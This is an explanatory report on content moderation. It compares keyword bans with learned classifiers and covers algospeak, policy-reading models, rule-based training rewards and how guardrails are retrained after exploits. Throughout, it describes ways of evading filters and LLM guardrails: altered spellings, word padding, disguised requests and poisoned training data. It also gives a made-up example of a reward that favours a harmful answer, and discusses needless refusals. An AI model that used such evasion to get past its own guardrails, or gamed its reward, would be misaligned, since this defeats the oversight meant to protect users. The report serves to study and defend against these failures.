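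People largely stopped using the banned terms, as the rule intended, but replaced them with close variants. The 17 restricted terms had an average of 40 variants each, and one had 107. A list can't easily keep up. If each letter of a ten-letter word has a single readable substitute, the word has 1,023 altered spellings, and banning 40 of them covers only about 4 percent.

Posts with the variant tags got 15 to 30 percent more likes and comments than posts with the original tags. The researchers think the variants exposed people to more content, because a search now brought up dozens of similar tags. Posts with the variants also discussed self-harm, isolation and suicidal thoughts more often than posts from the wider community of people with eating disorders.

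Georgia Tech concludes that the ban made things worse. The variants clearly came after the ban, but its effect on engagement is harder to establish. The most committed members may have been the most likely to adopt new tags, and they might have liked and commented more anyway. The study's summary also gives no count of people who gave up on the subject, or never found it, because the ordinary search term stopped working.

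Stewart, Chancellor and colleagues (2017) studied more than two million Instagram posts in *#anorexia, #anarexia, #anarexyia* and found that altered spellings in the pro-eating disorder community persisted and became more frequent over time. People who promote eating disorders now also use coded images, and *Zeitgeist-Aware Multimodal (ZAM) Datasets of Pro-Eating Disorder Short-Form Videos* (2026) points out that no ban on words can catch these.

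The Instagram users could get almost perfect feedback on the rule with little effort. Searching for a banned tag returned an empty page, and searching for a variant showed whether it still worked.

### Algospeak and the rules people imagine

Many people on social media now replace sensitive words with euphemisms, symbols or altered spellings because they think an algorithm will otherwise hide their posts. This practice, known as algospeak, looks like the Instagram variants, but it is often unclear whether there is any rule behind it.

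YouTube told BBC News that it has no list of banned or restricted words, and Meta and TikTok said much the same (*The words you can't say on the internet*, 2025). If that is true, people who swap single words to avoid moderation are responding either to a classifier that considers the whole post or to a restriction that doesn't exist.

In August 2025, thousands of people posted about a music festival in Los Angeles that didn't exist. The festival was code for protests against immigration raids, and people used it because they believed platforms were hiding the protests. According to the linguist Adam Aleksic, cited by BBC News, there was no evidence of this suppression. The code made the videos popular because viewers enjoyed being in on it, and that popularity convinced people that the censorship was real.

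A poster who changes a word and gets more views cannot tell whether the word made the difference, because people don't normally post both versions of a video to otherwise identical audiences. Posters can therefore go on believing that the new wording helps even if no rule or classifier responds to the change. One popular creator told BBC News, "None of us know what works".

In China, one of the rules is real. Zhao's *Altering Words to Evade Perceived Moderation* (2026) examined the captions of 200,913 Chinese film-summary videos from 96 YouTube channels. Most of the channels also post on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. About 80 percent of the channels altered words, though only 15 percent of the videos contained an alteration. Zhao counted only words in which Latin letters replaced Chinese characters, so the true figures are higher.

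Creators most often altered words about killing, in 5.5 percent of uses. They also altered more than 10,000 superlatives such as "most" and "first". These words are harmless, but Chinese advertising law forbids absolute claims, and Douyin warns merchants about them. A Douyin vice-president has said the restrictions apply only to e-commerce and many supposed sensitive words are rumours. Creators nevertheless alter superlatives in ordinary film summaries.

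They seem to have some idea of where the real rule applies. In videos containing an advertisement, they altered 3.0 percent of superlatives, compared with 2.2 percent in other videos that the same channels posted on the same days. But they altered only 2.6 percent of words about drugs and poison in videos with advertisements, compared with 5.4 percent in the others. The comparison includes only 498 videos with advertisements, so the differences could partly be due to chance.

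Zhao also ran a sample of captions, with the original words restored, through two commercial tools that creators use to check for risky language. The sample contained 171 words that creators had altered, and at least one tool flagged 61 of them. The tools also produced 947 and 3,116 warnings, mostly about words that creators had left alone. If the creators and the tools were all using the same real list, they should have agreed much more closely. Zhao acknowledges that the tools may be poor, but creators who heed them would still be relying on guesses.

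Zhao concludes that users' beliefs about moderation shape algospeak more than the moderation itself does. The evidence supports this for many individual words, but it can't show that the beliefs are generally wrong, because the videos came from YouTube and Zhao could not test what Douyin's systems do with either version of a word.

There are also good reasons for suspicion. BBC News describes leaked documents from 2019 in which TikTok told moderators to suppress posts by people they considered ugly, poor or disabled. TikTok says it has ended this practice. Meta openly limited political content between 2023 and 2025. Erika Marzano, an audience development manager at the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle, says in *How journalists can decode 'algospeak' on social media* that TikTok sometimes flags the broadcaster's videos about drug policy or extremism almost immediately. This suggests that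 a classifier is reacting to the subject, though a keyword list could produce the same result.

*How do people use self-censorship to avoid having their content suppressed* (University of Illinois, 2024) reports that people from marginalised groups expressed the most fear of suppression. TikTok publishes no statistics that would show whether that fear is justified.

Algospeak is weak evidence of reward hacking because people use it for different reasons. Someone who disguises a threat to lower its harm score is exploiting a gap between the score and the policy. A news editor who disguises the name of a drug is trying to avoid a false positive, and someone who writes about an imaginary festival may not be affecting any score. All of them make their posts harder to understand. *Algospeak, Hiding in the Open* (Fillies, Robertson and Hancock, 2026) reports that heavier alteration lowered both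 detection and comprehension in tests on language models.

Harmless algospeak may also create new false positives. Graham's filter could safely treat a misspelled drug name as a sign of spam because almost nobody but spammers used it. If journalists, support groups and people promoting self-harm all use the same substitute word, a classifier trained mainly on the harmful examples could learn to penalise everyone who uses it.

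### The two compared

| | Fixed rule set | Learned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Where the gap lies | Between the listed conditions and the policy, where anyone with the list can look for it | Between the learned proxy and the policy, where only testing reveals it |
| How people discover it | By reading the list, or with a few tries if it is secret | By trying many variants, or by chance |
| Whether an exploit transfers | To any platform with the same rule | Often to classifiers with similar training, but unreliably |
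| What a repair changes | Only posts that meet the new condition | Possibly the score of any post |
| Who suffers false positives | People who use a listed term innocently | People whose posts resemble violations in the training data |
| Whether the platform can explain a decision on appeal | Yes, by naming the condition | Only roughly, unless a person judges the post afresh |

Evidence is mixed on whether an exploit for one classifier works on another. In one study that Graham-Cumming describes, padded spam got past one statistical filter but not another, though the test messages lacked most of the header information that filters normally use. Lowd and Meek tried several public sources of innocent words, and the best source for one filter was the worst for the other. It took 112 words from that source to get past the naive Bayes filter and 735 to get past the maximum entropy filter. The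 LLM judges discussed earlier shared far more of their mistakes than chance would predict, so an exploit for one is more likely to work on another.

Personal filters also limited how well an exploit that beat one filter worked on others. The words that most strongly suggest an email is legitimate are the names of the recipient's friends and the vocabulary of their job, and Graham argued that a spammer can't know these for each recipient. A social network usually applies one classifier to everybody, so a poster who finds an exploit can use it on the whole audience.

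The effects of changing a rule set are easier to predict than those of retraining a classifier. Banning one more spelling affects only posts that contain it, but retraining can change the scores of posts that have nothing to do with the exploit, as Jigsaw's updates to Perspective showed.

The last row of the table matters most to people whose posts are removed. The comedian Alex Pearlman told BBC News that TikTok removed several of his videos about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein in one day, while Instagram and YouTube left the same videos up. TikTok didn't say which sentence was the problem, and Pearlman's appeals failed. He then began using a code name for Epstein, which he says many viewers don't understand. If TikTok had cited a specific rule, he could have complied with it or argued that it didn't apply.

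Readable rules don't always produce decisions that people can interpret. Some early spam filters added up points for dozens of hand-written conditions. Graham objected that neither users nor developers knew what the total meant, whereas a trained filter estimated the probability that a message was spam.

### Secrecy and openness

Platforms often keep the details of moderation secret because publishing them would help people evade it. This reason is strongest for a banned-word list, since anyone who reads the list knows exactly what to avoid. It is weaker for a classifier, because people can learn to evade one without seeing how it works. Lowd and Meek's probing used only the filter's verdicts, so keeping the model secret would not have stopped it.

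Withholding the verdicts would be more effective. Graham-Cumming considers it vital that spammers get no feedback, and email systems can withhold it because a sender has no particular right to know where a message went. On social media, users can see whether their posts are still up. A platform could hide its decisions by quietly showing a post to fewer people, but that would create the uncertainty in which algospeak spreads and leave the author with no visible decision to appeal.

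The EFF compares secret moderation to having a boss who won't tell employees what their job is in case they only pretend to do it. It also describes Tracking Exposed, a small European collective that asked volunteers to install browser add-ons and used the data to study what platforms promote and hide. Such research could replace some of the guesswork, but it also gives evaders better information.

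Graham proposed judging a filter by how well it would hold up against spammers who fully understood how it worked. He published his method and let each user's own mail determine the weights, so spammers could know the whole algorithm and still lack the mail that set the weights.

A platform with a single classifier can't copy this, but it can decide separately whether to publish its policy, its model weights and its error rates. Publishing the policy helps evaders little, because it doesn't show where the classifier departs from the policy, which is where the exploits are. Publishing the weights helps them much more, since anyone can then test variants privately without risking an account. Publishing error rates for each language and type of content falls in between. It would show evaders roughly where to look, but it would also let speakers of a badly served language prove that the classifier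 works poorly for them.

### Models that read the policy

Some newer systems combine written rules with a learned model. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025 for anyone to download, takes a policy and a piece of content, reasons about them in writing and gives a verdict. Zentropi's CoPE also takes a policy, and answers one yes-or-no question about the content with a confidence level.

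Karg's site *Would it stay up?* uses CoPE to apply nine platforms' written hate speech rules to the same test statements. It covers 29 versions of these rules since 2022. Because the statements stay the same, a different verdict under a new version suggests that the change in wording caused it. This comparison would be impossible with a conventional classifier, which doesn't take the policy as input. Karg stresses that the verdicts come from a model applying the rules and don't show what the platforms remove.

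CoPE makes mistakes when a rule is short and broad. Snapchat bans content that demeans people or promotes discrimination on grounds that include immigration status. Karg wrote a statement criticising immigration policy, intended to be acceptable, but CoPE classified it as a violation under three versions of Snapchat's rules. It made the same mistake under TikTok's 2023 rule, with 73 percent confidence. Karg attributes this to the rules, which do little to distinguish criticism of a policy from an attack on people.

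Human reviewers also have trouble with vague rules, but they can ask what the company meant. CoPE has to rely on its training, so where a rule is unclear, its verdict depends on a learned proxy. The form of the question also affects the verdict. Some platforms can remove a post, limit its reach or label it, and Karg had to query CoPE about each outcome separately because combining two in one query changed its answers.

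Models that read a written policy can therefore be gamed in both ways. An optimiser can search a published policy for loopholes, as with any rule, and can also search for content that the model misreads, as with any classifier. If the model can be downloaded, as gpt-oss-safeguard can, the optimiser can run the second search in private and without a time limit.

A platform can easily add a sentence to the policy to close a loophole in these models, and everyone can see what it added, but it is harder to verify that the verdicts change. In Alloula and colleagues' study, LLM judges made only a fraction of the changes that altered policies called for. Those judges were mostly general-purpose models, and one built to follow policies may do better, but a platform would need to rescore a set of test posts after each edit to find out.

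When a user appeals, a policy-reading model can cite a clause to support its decision. This is more useful than a bare score because it gives the user something specific to dispute. But the citation is only weak evidence that the clause determined the decision, as Chance and Chang's results on reclaimed slurs suggest.

### Rewards built from explicit statements

Developers can divide a training reward in a similar way. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes one method. Developers write short true-or-false statements about a chatbot's reply, such as "the reply declines the request" or "the reply lectures the user." A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true. The training program multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results to get one part of the reward.

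The made-up example below shows how such a reward can still fail. A chatbot receives a dangerous request, and the grader misjudges a harmful answer written in a polite, regretful tone.

| Statement | Weight | Probability for a preachy refusal | Probability for the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reply declines the request | +2 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| The reply lectures the user | −1 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
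| The reply gives harmful details | −4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| Total reward | | 1.1 | 1.2 |

The harmful answer earns slightly more, so training would favour it. With correct probabilities of 0, 0 and 1, it would have earned −4. The weights are readable and sensible, but the probabilities come from a learned model with its own shortcuts, such as some LLM judges' preference for apologies.

Scoring each judgement separately, rather than giving a single harm score, lets a developer see where the reward went wrong. If a harmful answer scores 0.1 on "gives harmful details", the developer knows which judgement failed and can improve it without changing the rest. With a single score of 0.1 for the whole reply, they would know only that something was wrong.

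The method also has the main weakness of rule sets because it covers only what somebody thought to write down. If no statement mentions refusing harmless requests, a model can refuse them without penalty. Adding statements can also create new gaps, as the keyword reward did in Yao and colleagues' experiment with image questions.

### When each works best

Fixed rules work best when the forbidden content has an identifying feature that is hard to change. A fingerprint of a known illegal file matches that file whatever caption a user posts with it. Links are the equivalent in spam. Graham expected filters to rely increasingly on them, because about 95 percent of his spam contained a link and it was the part spammers would find hardest to change.

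People can also know a fixed rule in advance, so they can follow it, show that they followed it, and challenge a decision that misapplies it. A platform can check what a new rule will do before launch, and opponents can't gradually retrain it. These benefits are large enough to justify a rule that catches less, provided that few people use the listed items innocently. Superlatives in Chinese captions don't meet that condition, and creators censor these ordinary words in videos the law was never meant to cover.

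Learned classifiers work best when prohibited content can take many forms. Nobody could list every way to threaten someone, and a list of single words can't distinguish a threat from a news report that quotes it. A classifier can also catch a variant that no moderator has seen, if it resembles enough of the training examples. Graham's filter missed less spam and produced fewer false positives than six months of hand-written rules.

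A classifier can deter exploitation by making it unprofitable, even if it can't prevent it entirely. Graham calculated that blocking 95 percent of spam would cut spammers' income by a factor of 20, and blocking 99.5 percent would cut it by a factor of 200, enough that most of them would do better to stop. Graham also wanted many different filters in use at once, so that a message tuned to get past one would be caught by the others.

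This economic argument applies to scams and advertising, where each extra attempt has to earn back its cost. It offers much less reassurance about people who post for other reasons. The Instagram users who promoted eating disorders had no income to lose, and working around the ban gave them new tags to gather under.

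## Repairing a classifier after an exploit is found

Developers usually repair a classifier by retraining it. They collect examples of the exploit, label them against the written policy, add them to the training data, and test the new version before deploying it. In the earlier example of threats written as stories, they would start with the 31 threats that the classifier missed.

Before retraining, developers should check whether the policy covers the content used in the exploit. If the policy doesn't mention fictional threats to real people, for example, annotators will disagree about how to label them and the classifier will learn from inconsistent labels. *SafeVision* (2025) describes an image classifier whose developers revise the policy, the training data and the model together. When the classifier's errors involve a kind of content the policy doesn't define, they have a language model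 update the policy first.

### Collecting and labelling examples

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a largely automated repair cycle at Sangfor, a Chinese technology company. Sangfor maintains a guardrail, a classifier that screens what users send to a chatbot and what the chatbot answers. For each confirmed failure, staff provide a description and at least 30 examples. Language models then write about 4,000 new training examples, half harmful and half harmless.

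Retraining without harmless examples could create a new shortcut. If every story in the training data contains a threat, the classifier can learn to treat stories as violations. *EXPGUARD* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports signs of a similar shortcut in existing guardrails. Some flagged harmful requests more often after a program had disguised them, probably because the guardrails were responding to the disguise rather than the content.

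Sangfor's system writes harmless examples that resemble the harmful ones. When the exploit is a new way of disguising requests, the system gives harmless requests the same disguise. When the problem is a new subject, such as helping people gamble, every harmless example is about that subject, for instance text that discourages gambling. The classifier then can't get the labels right from the disguise or the subject alone.

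The system also looks for harmful subjects that nobody has reported. It turns each conversation into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares it with the ten most similar training examples:

novelty = average of (1 − similarity) over those ten examples

One method keeps conversations that are more unusual than 99 percent of the training examples and shows staff any group of at least 30 similar ones. Staff then decide whether the group is a new kind of harm or just a new topic. This method can't find an exploit that looks like familiar, harmless content.

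Sangfor takes 16 to 24 hours to release a repair, including about two hours of human work, compared with 40 to 90 hours for the manual process. In two months from April 2026, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats without people taking over. These figures show how quickly Sangfor can release a repair, but not how long each repair lasts.

False positives need repair too. The system in *Lattice* (2026) collects harmless conversations that a guardrail wrongly flagged, makes the guardrail less sensitive, and tests each proposed change on held-out data.

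### Testing the repaired version

Developers need to test the new version on old exploits, new examples of the latest exploit, and ordinary content. The new examples must differ from the training data by more than a few words. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) uses one pool of examples to design a repair and another to test it, and does not split near-copies or variants from the same campaign between the two. Otherwise a classifier could pass by recognising rewordings of what it had already seen. This guardrail reads a written list of permitted and forbidden intents, so its developers mostly repair it by rewriting the list. Other models that read a policy, however, have changed their verdicts less than a new policy required.

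Passing old tests is weak evidence that a classifier will resist new exploits. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that guardrails detected 54 to 91 percent of harmful prompts from public collections but only 3 to 50 percent of newly written ones.

Retraining can also make a classifier worse on data it used to classify correctly. *AdaptiveGuard* (2025) checked for this by testing a guardrail on familiar data after each small update. The guardrail reached its best detection rate on a new kind of attack after a median of two updates, though the slowest case took 38.

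The test on ordinary content has to be large because false positives are rare. On the hypothetical platform, the classifier wrongly flags 80 of 99,000 acceptable posts, or about 0.08 percent. A test with 1,000 acceptable posts would produce about one false positive. A repair that doubled the rate would add about one more, which testers couldn't distinguish from chance, but it would wrongly flag another 80 posts on the whole platform. Testers can learn more from a small sample if they include harmless content that looks dangerous, as *DARWIN* (2026) does alongside six standard sets of harmless prompts. But they can't use such a sample to measure the false positive rate in ordinary use.

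Developers should also compare the old and new versions at the same false positive rate, because any classifier catches more violations with a lower threshold. Choi and colleagues used this method to compare WildGuard with their own guardrail, ExpGuard, which specialises in finance, medicine and law. With thresholds set so that each guardrail wrongly flagged 1 percent of harmless prompts in these fields, ExpGuard caught 86.2 percent of the harmful ones and WildGuard caught 67.0 percent.

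### Evidence that retraining helps

Retraining worked on early spam filters, within limits. In *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks* (2008), Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge sorted 36,674 emails by date, then repeatedly trained filters on one batch and tested them on the next. They padded half of the test spam with harmless words and held precision at 90 percent. One filter caught 98.6 percent of spam without padding, but only 56.7 percent when each padded message had 500 added words.

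When Jorgensen and colleagues added ten padding words to half of the training spam, the filter caught about 75 percent of the test spam, and adding more words helped further. But the padding in the training and test messages came from the same list of 1,000 words, and they stress that retraining protects a filter only if spammers keep using the same words.

Choi and colleagues retrained ExpGuard with 270 disguised harmful requests that a program had written about its specialist fields. The original ExpGuard was only slightly better than WildGuard at detecting such requests, but the retrained version, ExpGuard+, clearly beat every guardrail it was compared with. The paper shows the detection rates only in a chart and gives no false positive rate for ExpGuard+. One of the four methods used to disguise the test requests had also produced the 270 training examples, so part of the test resembled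 the training data. Even so, the result suggests that a small, well-chosen addition can make a noticeable difference, since the original training set had nearly 57,000 examples.

In *Fooling LLM Safety Guards into Judging the Wrong Text* (2026), retraining a guardrail cut the share of manipulated inputs it wrongly passed from 75 percent to about 1 percent. By design, the retraining did not improve the guardrail's detection of harmful content in general.

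These repairs dealt with known kinds of exploit, but people who see a classifier's decisions can keep changing what they write. In *EvoHarmBench*, Jian, Cui and colleagues (2026) found that seven leading language models used as moderators missed an average of 80.3 percent of adaptively rewritten Chinese-language samples, and that fine-tuning smaller models on fixed moderation data barely helped. Developers should therefore expect to keep repairing a classifier for as long as it is in use.

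### How a repair can move the gap

Fixing one weakness in a classifier can create another, as the toy word filter shows. Its harmless tokens each had a weight of −0.6, so adding six of them to a threat got it past the filter. Retraining on padded threats could change those weights to zero.

| Message | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
| Threat with two suspect tokens and six harmless ones | 0.35 | 0.95 |
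| News report with one suspect token and six harmless ones | 0.07 | 0.73 |

The company now deletes the threat, but it also sends the news report to human review, where previously the report would have stayed up.

Once Jorgensen and colleagues had added 30 harmless words to each padded training message, padding made spam easier for their filters to catch. The filters had started to treat words from legitimate email as signs of spam, so with a fixed threshold they could have flagged more legitimate messages.

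The researchers also tried a filter with a different structure. It sorts a message's words into spam-like, neutral and legitimate groups, scores each group separately, and flags the message if any group looks like spam. Harmless words then can't cancel out suspicious ones. The same padding reduced the share of spam caught only from 96.3 to 92.7 percent, even without retraining on padded spam. However, this filter caught slightly less unpadded spam than the simpler one. Separate scoring can also cause false positives. In the toy example, the news report's suspect token would score 0.73 whatever the rest of the report contained.

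Better training data can also improve a classifier on some content while making it worse on other content. Choi and colleagues replaced the model that wrote ExpGuard's example answers with a more capable one. F1 for answers in the specialist fields rose from 0.927 to 0.945, but average F1 on public benchmarks fell from 0.785 to 0.743.

A simpler repair is to treat all borderline content as harmful. The moderation model Aegis Guard has a defensive version that does this and a permissive version that treats borderline content as safe. In Choi and colleagues' tests on public sets of prompts, the defensive version missed 16.2 percent of harmful prompts on average, compared with 29.4 percent for the permissive one. But the defensive version wrongly flagged 28.0 percent of harmless prompts, compared with 12.8 percent for the permissive one.

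### When users' posts become training data

Retraining on users' posts lets users influence the classifier. In 2008 Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed that someone who controlled 1 percent of a spam filter's training messages could make the filter useless. They also showed that screening training messages by their effect on accuracy stopped this broad attack but not one aimed at blocking particular emails.

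On a social network, people could use such influence to make the classifier treat a rival group's ordinary vocabulary as a sign of abuse. A platform can reduce the risk by limiting how many training examples come from one account or campaign, and by testing each new version on posts that users could not choose. Sangfor's method also helps because staff confirm each failure and language models write the new training examples, though users' messages can still influence what those models write.

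### Alternatives to retraining

A larger classifier makes fewer errors but costs more to run. Choi and colleagues trained four sizes of model on the same data.

| Parameters | F1 on public sets of prompts | F1 on specialist prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 0.779 | 0.896 |
| 3 billion | 0.787 | 0.913 |
| 7 billion | 0.857 | 0.933 |
| 14 billion | 0.877 | 0.953 |

Going from 7 to 14 billion parameters raised F1 by 0.02 on both tests, but it would about double the cost of screening each post, since running costs grow roughly in proportion to model size. By comparison, training the 7-billion-parameter version took about three hours on four high-end graphics processors. Recent examples may matter more than size, since Sangfor's guardrail, with 1.7 billion parameters, outperformed fixed guardrails with up to 9 billion on six new threats.

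Using several classifiers also multiplies the running cost. Suppose the hypothetical platform flags a post whenever either of two equally accurate classifiers does. If their errors are independent, missed violations fall from 280 to about 78, while false positives double to about 160. But LLM judges often make the same mistakes, so the real gain would probably be smaller, and an exploit that gets past both classifiers would still work every time.

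Limits on repeated attempts make exploits harder to find. If tries are independent, limiting a poster on the hypothetical platform to two rewordings instead of five lowers the chance of success from 81 to 48 percent. A limit does much less once an exploit is known, because a poster may need only one try. In the earlier example, 67 percent of the threats written as stories got through on the first try. A determined poster can get around a limit by opening more accounts. Limits also restrict users trying to fix a post the classifier wrongly removed.

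Random human review can reveal exploits that nobody has reported. On the hypothetical platform, a person who reads 1,000 randomly chosen posts that the classifier left up will find about three violations. If an exploit raised the number of missed violations from 280 to 2,800, the reviewer would find about 28. The review would take a little over eight hours at 30 seconds per post. Finding a rarer exploit would require a larger sample, and nearly all the posts in it would be harmless.

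Regularly replacing the classifier can stop old exploits from working if the new one doesn't rely on the same shortcuts. A replacement trained on the same data may well rely on them too. Each change also makes harm scores harder to compare over time, as Perspective's updates did.

When the optimiser is a training run, developers can add a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Experiments by Gao, Raychev and their colleagues gave little evidence that this helps. Wang and colleagues point out that limiting optimisation doesn't fix an unreliable reward, and recommend combining such limits with changes to the reward.

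Stopping early can help more. In the made-up best-of-n example, harm was lowest with about 30 replies to choose from and rose after that. Finding the right stopping point requires human labels or a reliable warning sign. Wang and colleagues describe methods that detect unusual patterns inside the reward model or estimate how uncertain its scores are.

### Choosing a repair for people or for models

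A platform can retrain its classifier quickly, limit attempts and check random posts, so that exploits take longer to find and stop working sooner. These repairs can't make people forget what they have learned about the classifier, but they suit human posters because each person can test relatively few variants of a post, usually without seeing its score.

Developers have much more control over a model in training. They can pause the run, change the reward, and return to a version from before the exploit appeared. Going back can be necessary because repairing the classifier doesn't remove behavior the model has already learned. Developers can also reduce the reward for suspicious answers, as Beigi and colleagues did with their Auditor.

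Retraining the classifier once is less useful here, because the model can try a huge number of outputs against the new version and receive an exact score for each. Wang and colleagues describe methods that keep updating the evaluator on the model's latest outputs, but warn that the evaluator and the model can come to share blind spots. Developers can guard against this by having people label some of those outputs and by testing the model with a second classifier that was not used to train it.

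If a model refuses needlessly, developers should change the reward rather than the classifier, as the Qwen3Guard developers did when they added helpfulness to their reward.
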